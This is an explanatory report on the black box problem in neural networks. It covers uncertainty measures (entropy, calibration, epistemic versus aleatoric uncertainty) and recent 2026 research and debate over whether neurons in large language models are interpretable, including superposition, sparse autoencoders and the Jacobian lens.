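# The black box problem in large neural networks and whether uncertainty measures can explain model behaviour

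## What a black box, an explanation and an uncertainty measure are

In machine learning, a system is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it turns one into the other. Large neural networks are the best-known case. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training through repeated small corrections based on examples. The language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters. Anyone with a copy of such a model can run it and read every parameter, but usually still cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

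Some researchers respond by studying the network's internal units, the properties it represents, and the connections that carry out a computation. Others measure the uncertainty of the network's outputs, and a few have proposed that such a measure is itself a kind of explanation. Whether an uncertainty measure can replace knowledge of the network's internals depends on what we expect an explanation to provide.

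### From an input to output probabilities

A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually in layers. In the standard account, which Stein and Raidl (2026) give in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function that works as a threshold. The weights and biases are the parameters. The numbers that the neurons compute for one particular input are activations. In a network that chooses among several outputs, the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each of them, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

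pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of output i. In a language model, the possible outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks. One of them is small enough to follow on paper. It takes two numbers, first x and then y, and its task is to identify the second largest, which here is the smaller of the two. It has ten parameters and two hidden neurons, which I will call A and B.

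ARC also built a version by hand in which every parameter is +1 or −1. If its inputs are x = 2 and then y = 1, A holds 2 and B holds 0 after the first number, because the activation function replaces negative sums with zero. After the second number, A holds 0 and B holds 1. The logit for "x is the answer" is A − B, which is −1, and the logit for "y is the answer" is B − A, which is +1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.12 for x and 0.88 for y, so the network correctly picks y.

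Whatever the inputs, A ends up holding the amount by which y exceeds x, or zero if it does not, and B holds the amount by which x exceeds y. A person who knows this rule understands the network completely. ARC could give a similar account of the trained version and could derive its error rate, roughly one in 13,000, from the weights alone.

### Why reading the parameters is not enough

This clarity disappears quickly as networks grow. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one that its researchers studied at length has 432, and it identifies the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. A person could work through one input by hand in fewer than 3,000 multiplications and inspect every intermediate result. ARC worked out that five of the network's sixteen hidden neurons track variants of the largest number so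 far, but most of the other eleven have dense connections that ARC could not interpret in the same way. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

ARC's standard is strict. An explanation must be an argument from the weights that predicts the network's accuracy at least as well as testing it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computing. Much weaker explanations can be useful. Still, the 432-parameter network shows that a person can follow every step of a network's calculation without knowing why the calculation works.

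*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the same point about much larger systems. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Its builders have a complete description of it, but they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

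Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a network requires a compact description, and that one may not exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list of rules for Go. Networks that classify ordinary photographs are hard to compress below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't interpret even the compressed versions. If most of what a network has learned is detail about a complicated world, a short summary will leave out much of what makes it work. This is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, which is in effect what researchers studying features and circuits are looking for.

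### Opacity, secrecy and scale

People call systems black boxes for different reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews the philosophical literature on this and cites Burrell's 2016 division of the sources of opacity into corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps it private; its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. Disclosure would remove that source of opacity, and training would help a judge who cannot read code. This report is concerned with opacity from scale and complexity, which the engineers of a large language model face even though they have both the weights and the expertise.

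This difficulty takes more than one form. Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in work on computer simulations, described computations as opaque because they have too many steps for anyone to check. Eric Winsberg, writing about climate models, described them as opaque because modellers do not fully know which features of a model account for its successes and failures. The 432-parameter network is opaque mainly in Winsberg's sense.

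Stein and Raidl add a distinction between prediction opacity, which concerns what a trained network has encoded, and learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that encoding. Designers can record every weight update and still not understand the training process, because it is sensitive to the random starting weights and the training data, and each update feeds back into the next. An explanation of one output need not explain this process.

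*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes three ways a model could be transparent. A person might be able to work through the whole model in reasonable time (simulatability). Each input, parameter and calculation might have an intuitive meaning (decomposability). Or people might understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for instance, that it reaches a unique solution (algorithmic transparency). A model can be transparent in one of these ways but not another. For example, a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network, although textbooks tend to present the linear model as the interpretable one.

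Lipton distinguished all of this from post-hoc explanations, which give information about a model without showing how it works. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, but moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A second model trained to write human-style justifications may produce plausible ones that do not describe the first model's decisions. Lipton advised anyone offering such an explanation to state its objective and then show that the explanation achieves it.

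### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Following that advice, one can put four questions to any candidate explanation of an output, whether it is a heat map, a circuit diagram or an entropy score:

1. Can people tell from it when an output is likely to be wrong?
2. Can they tell what produced this output and not another?
3. Can they tell what change would alter the output?
4. Has anyone confirmed the answer by intervening?

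A warning about likely errors is useful even without an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without understanding its inner workings, much as they came to trust microscopes, provided that other methods independently check the results. But a model can be reliable on past data for a bad reason. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Checking the model's confidence scores against the same records would probably not have revealed the problem.

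The wording "this output and not another" comes from research on how people explain things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. The answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on whether the alternative was leaving it closed or opening the window. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes a condition for such answers that the philosopher Peter Lipton gave in 1990: an explanation of why P happened and Q did not must name something that caused P and had no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening.

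ARC's hand-built network fits the condition neatly. It pointed to y rather than x because neuron B was active and neuron A was not.

David-Hillel Ruben has argued that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrastive explanations without a special theory. Even if he is right, contrastive explanations are still attractive in practice because they have to cover only the difference between two outcomes, not the whole model.

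People can sometimes find out what change would alter the output without looking inside the network. In the small network, raising y above 2 flips the answer, and anyone could discover this by trying inputs, without knowing that A and B exist.

Researchers test claims about a network's internals by changing them. In ablation, they switch off an internal component and observe the output. In the example, setting B to zero makes both logits zero and both probabilities 0.5, so the decision did depend on B. In steering, they shift the activations in a chosen direction. Adding 2 to A makes the network assign x a probability of 0.88, even though the inputs are the same.

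A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether x was larger than y. It is a weaker tool because even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Activations are even harder to interpret in large language models because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to address this with sparse autoencoders.

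### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

An uncertainty measure is a number that expresses how unsure a model is about an output. The most common one is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, the distribution (0.9, 0.1) has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has zero.

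The distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, although they favour opposite answers. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, treat this as an advantage, because a clinic that wants to pass doubtful cancer cases to a doctor may need to know only how unsure the model is, not which answer it favours. But entropy cannot, by itself, explain why the model said "cancer" and not "no cancer", because it stays the same when the two probabilities are swapped.

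Probabilities are useful as warnings only if they are calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are correct. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose the clinic's system calls a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of error. If the model is overconfident, the system calls too rarely, and patients get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need. An underconfident model wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right.

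A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model that gives every patient the overall rate of the disease is perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers often measure how well a score separates good answers from bad ones with AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If an uncertainty score detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.8, then in 80% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, so a high AUROC does not show that the scores are calibrated.

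### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or ambiguous, as when a medical test is unreliable. More data of the same kind does not remove this data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data do not determine which model is right. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer model whose training set contains few young patients.

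Telling the two apart requires several predictions for the same input. Researchers can train several networks from different random starting weights, an ensemble, or they can treat the weights as uncertain quantities and sample plausible settings. They then compare the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average entropy of the single predictions:

H(averaged prediction) = average H(single predictions) + remainder

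The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right is the data uncertainty, and the remainder, called mutual information, is the model uncertainty. Model uncertainty is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

Take two sets of four predictions, each about a question with two possible answers:

| Four predictions | Averaged prediction | Total | Data | Model |
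|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) four times | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (0.9, 0.1) twice and (0.1, 0.9) twice | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

When all four networks predict (0.5, 0.5), each is as unsure as their average, so model uncertainty is zero. When they split, each is fairly confident, with an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, but they call for different remedies. A better medical test might help when the networks are all unsure, and more training examples might help when they disagree.

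The split depends on the set of models used to calculate it. If four networks have all learned the same mistake, they will agree, and the calculation will return zero model uncertainty. It also misses some errors that come from choosing the wrong kind of model, such as fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. The formula compares different models, so applying it to several answers from a single language model requires further assumptions. Even when the split works well, it does not refer to any feature of the input or component of the network.

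### Three projects that are easy to confuse

Work that combines uncertainty with explanation has at least three aims. One is to use a model's uncertainty to explain its output, as one study of a student-performance network does. If a model gave a patient a 60% chance of cancer, for example, this approach would offer the model's uncertainty as the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues make a weaker claim. They call uncertainty a form of transparency that complements explanations of why a model behaves as it does.

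Explaining where the uncertainty comes from is a different task. CLUE, a method Bhatt and colleagues mention, identifies the input features responsible for a model's uncertainty. For this patient, it might pick out an ambiguous test result. The entropy is then what needs explaining, so the explanation has to come from something other than the entropy itself.

An explanation can also be uncertain. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, use the term "explanation uncertainty" only for this, and distinguish it from the explanation of an uncertain prediction. They compute a saliency explanation many times, with several networks or with random variation inside one network, and measure how much the results differ. If five networks rank the patient's test result as the most important input and five others rank it last, a doctor has reason to distrust the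 ranking.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also tested whether such a spread behaves sensibly by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. They reasoned that the explanations should become less certain as a result. On a dataset of Californian house prices, only ensembles passed consistently. With Flipout, a method that samples the weights at random, the explanations became more certain as more layers were randomised. A narrow spread can therefore accompany an explanation of a network that has lost what it learned.

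## Reading the neurons of large language models

One of ARC's networks has ten parameters, and a person can learn what each one does. Reading all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter language model, at one per second without a break, would take about 2,200 years.

Neurons are a more practical unit because there are far fewer of them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. At five minutes each, labelling them would take about 38,000 hours, or roughly 18 years of full-time work. The labels would still omit interactions between neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs.

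Automation has made it feasible to test every neuron in a model. For *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B up and then down, each time asking the model "Who are you?" A second language model sorted the replies. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 gave an identity other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up. No human has checked the labels, and a strong push on a single question reveals little about what a neuron does in ordinary use. Labour is now a smaller obstacle than the possibility that a neuron may have no meaning that a short label could express.

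### What a neuron in a language model does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into logits for the next token.

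In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. When g = 4, the activation is 7.9 if u = 2 and −7.9 if u = −2. When g = −4, the gate is nearly closed, so the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.14 for either value of u.

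The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation reverses the vector's direction, so the same neuron may do one job when its activation is strongly positive and another when strongly negative. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Zoom In* (Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the neurons and circuits of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It describes a neuron in the network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons like this one, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, make it hard to explain a computation neuron by neuron. If ten neurons take part and each has two unrelated meanings, there are 1,024 ways to read the computation.

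*Zoom In* also suggested a cause. The network appeared to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons, as if it had too few neurons to give each feature its own. This idea became the superposition hypothesis. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, superposition occurs when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. "Linearly" means that each feature has its own direction in activation space and is stronger the further the activations extend in that direction.

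A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features register at half their true strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

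The number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in size. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream, this is about 0.016, which puts the two directions within roughly one degree of perpendicular. But these small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If k unrelated features have strength 1, they disturb the reading of any other feature by about √(k/d), which in Llama is 0.16 for a hundred features and 0.5 for a thousand.

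In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks did store extra features this way, as long as each feature was absent from most inputs.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. The first feature raises both neurons' activations equally, and the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other. A model could also have neurons that each respond to a single feature and still have superposition elsewhere, such as in the residual stream.

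### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need to recover those directions before they can label anything. From 2023, the usual tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. Researchers train one as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Each token yields one vector, x. The language model itself stays unchanged.
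2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this step as f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where g is a function that usually replaces negative numbers with zero. An autoencoder eight times as wide as Llama's residual stream has 32,768 features.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the features: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
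4. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on the feature strengths: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f.
5. Researchers then look at the texts in which each feature is strongest and give it a label, or have a language model do so.

Without the penalty, an autoencoder could copy x perfectly by using thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result. But the penalty also distorts the copy. Suppose x contains a feature of strength a, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the total loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 disappears. Some newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, but they drop the rest.

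The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture, but the later layers of the language model still use it. Researchers can replace x with x̂ and study a slightly different model, or keep the error and have an unlabelled component that affects the output. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, allowed the error term into the circuits they built from autoencoder features, so a circuit of labelled features could contain one item that nobody could interpret.

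Arora and colleagues list two other problems. In feature splitting, a single feature in one autoencoder becomes several narrower features in another. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive for "snake" because a separate snake feature covers that word. The label "begins with S" would then be wrong, but the error would be hard to notice from the texts in which the feature is active.

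### From the low point of 2023 back to neurons

Researchers accepted these drawbacks because the neurons themselves looked impossible to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons, and by its most generous measure about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

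Part of the problem may have been which values researchers examined. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, point out that earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the output of the MLP, after the contributions of all its neurons had merged into one vector. They instead used the activations of individual neurons before this step. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons, but nothing comparable applies to the entries of the merged vector.

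They compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes", and after "The athlete that the manager" it should prefer "likes". For each type of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs to score how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all others to their average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was faithfulness:

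faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

In the baseline model, every neuron is set to its average activation. If the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits, the baseline by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their average activations, which should remove the preference.

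Circuits built from single-neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the merged outputs. With a better method for scoring contributions, a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of 459,000, passed both tests almost perfectly, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. But the tests cover only one grammatical choice in sentences built from templates, and a small circuit can still contain neurons that nobody understands.

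### Goodfire's case that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, makes a much broader claim. From early checks on Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

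When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had neurons for specific cars.

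Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons in which a car feature seemed to be hidden. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, he attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

In his view, much of what still looks polysemantic arises because neurons gradually extend what they respond to during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture. In other cases, the measuring tool gave a misleading result. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool analysed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often responding to "boat" coming next.

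Each of these examples is persuasive, but they also show how much the 90% figure depends on judgement. A neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could be counted as having one function or three. Cammarata says the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing, and that he included it partly because early readers felt lost without a number. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

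Other evidence on image networks is less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet with principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this may be another case of an old architecture whose neurons are hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that not all neural networks have easily interpretable neurons.

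*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, the typical probability it gives the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small rise could hide a larger decline on rare or difficult tasks.

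Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

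- Detection: from the description alone, another model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place. For strong activations, this restored 73% of the performance that it was possible to restore.
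- Synthesis: a model used the description to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the easiest to overestimate, because even an imprecise description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be a harder test. Simulation is more demanding because the description has to supply numbers that the rest of the model can use. It also involves intervening on the model, unlike labelling neurons only by reading example texts. In simulation, the descriptions still missed about a quarter of what the neurons contributed, even in the range where neurons are easiest to describe.

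### What a neuron adds, and the Jacobian lens

Most earlier work labelled neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts does not mention "John". But its effect on the output is the same in both cases. Its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its fixed vector.

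Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' outputs into words using the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer directly by the final matrix that produces the logits. This works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle layer as at the end. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in a direction's meaning between those points.

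Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to it will alter the final residual stream at that position and at later positions, t′. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of the final stream changes for a small change in each entry of h. In any single text, these effects partly reflect what that text happens to be about. The researchers therefore averaged the matrix over many positions and a thousand texts:

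J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t, and all texts

They then used this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is a rescaling step and W_U is the final matrix. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that h tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. Replacing h with a neuron's output vector gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes.

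The lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. It treats the effect of a change as proportional to its size, which is accurate only for small changes. Because it is an average, it can also miss effects that occur only in particular contexts. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and then combines the matrices, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor results.

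With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't count neurons that add one concept at their positive pole and an unrelated one at their negative pole, because they never add both together, but such neurons still need two labels. The result is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, but it measures something else.

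They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many neurons but still readable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by their labels and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This is good evidence that the labels describe something real about the neurons, because the neurons had no extra training that could have made up for a wrong label.

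### How many neurons it takes

A research group tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post, inneratom-ai (2026) fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. The share of neurons fell as models grew, as one would expect if larger models were cleaner. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, which use a single MLP in each layer with no experts to choose from:

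| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At five minutes per neuron, labelling the 286,000 neurons involved in predicting a single token would take more than eleven working years. The labels could be reused for the next token, but anyone explaining the whole prediction would still have to work out how all those neurons combined to produce it.

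The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's own model. Each layer of that model has a shared expert that is always active, in addition to the experts that the router selects, and Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. With it included, the rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the loss within the same limit. The correction is moderate, and the model still looks sparse.

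The group also found that expert neurons look clean because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens before the neurons receive them. When the group replaced the router's grouping in two mixture-of-experts models with one from a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They have announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

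### Superposition in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with part of Goodfire's view but for different reasons. She believes that models close to full capacity compress features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, not in the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the need to correct errors would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. The residual stream also has a much greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. She also cites a Goodfire method for breaking a model's parameters into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

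Linsefors presents this as a belief, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. If she is right, people could label every neuron correctly and still have trouble interpreting the connections between them. One neuron's direct effect on a later one depends on the dot product between the vector the first adds to the residual stream and the weights the second applies to it. Because so many neurons share so few dimensions, most of these products will not be exactly zero, even for unrelated neurons.

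Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call connections between a model's components interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which wrongly suggests that one contributes to the other. In an earlier study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. But until recently, researchers had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific interference weights and measure their effects. To do this, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether the effect helps or harms. Researchers still needed a one-layer model for this in August 2026, which suggests that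 they are far from reading the connections of a large one.

Labels for directions have a similar weakness. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered a model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. These results show that a label obtained at one strength may be wrong at another, which is a reason to test labels by intervening at several strengths. They do not show that a model's own neurons behave this way, because Hewitt had to search for the vectors.

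### Labelled parts and explained behaviour

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata has said that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

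Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right because they use different standards. Cammarata estimates the share of neurons whose function people can name. By ARC's stricter standard, even the 432-parameter network remains largely unexplained. Many explanations require naming the parts, but the names alone are not enough to predict what the parts will do together.

Suppose a model names John the Ripper as a password-cracking tool, and someone asks why it did not name Hashcat, another such tool. From the label of the "John" neuron, they can learn that the neuron raised the probability of "John", but not why it was active, whether other neurons would have produced the same answer without it, or what kept the model from answering "Hashcat". To find out, they would have to trace the neuron's inputs and switch neurons off, as researchers have done for single answers from Claude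 3.5 Haiku.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), proposes testing an explanation by whether it helps people predict what a model will do better than reading the prompt would. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, because people want to understand language models largely because the models may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post suggests testing explanations on nonsense text, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

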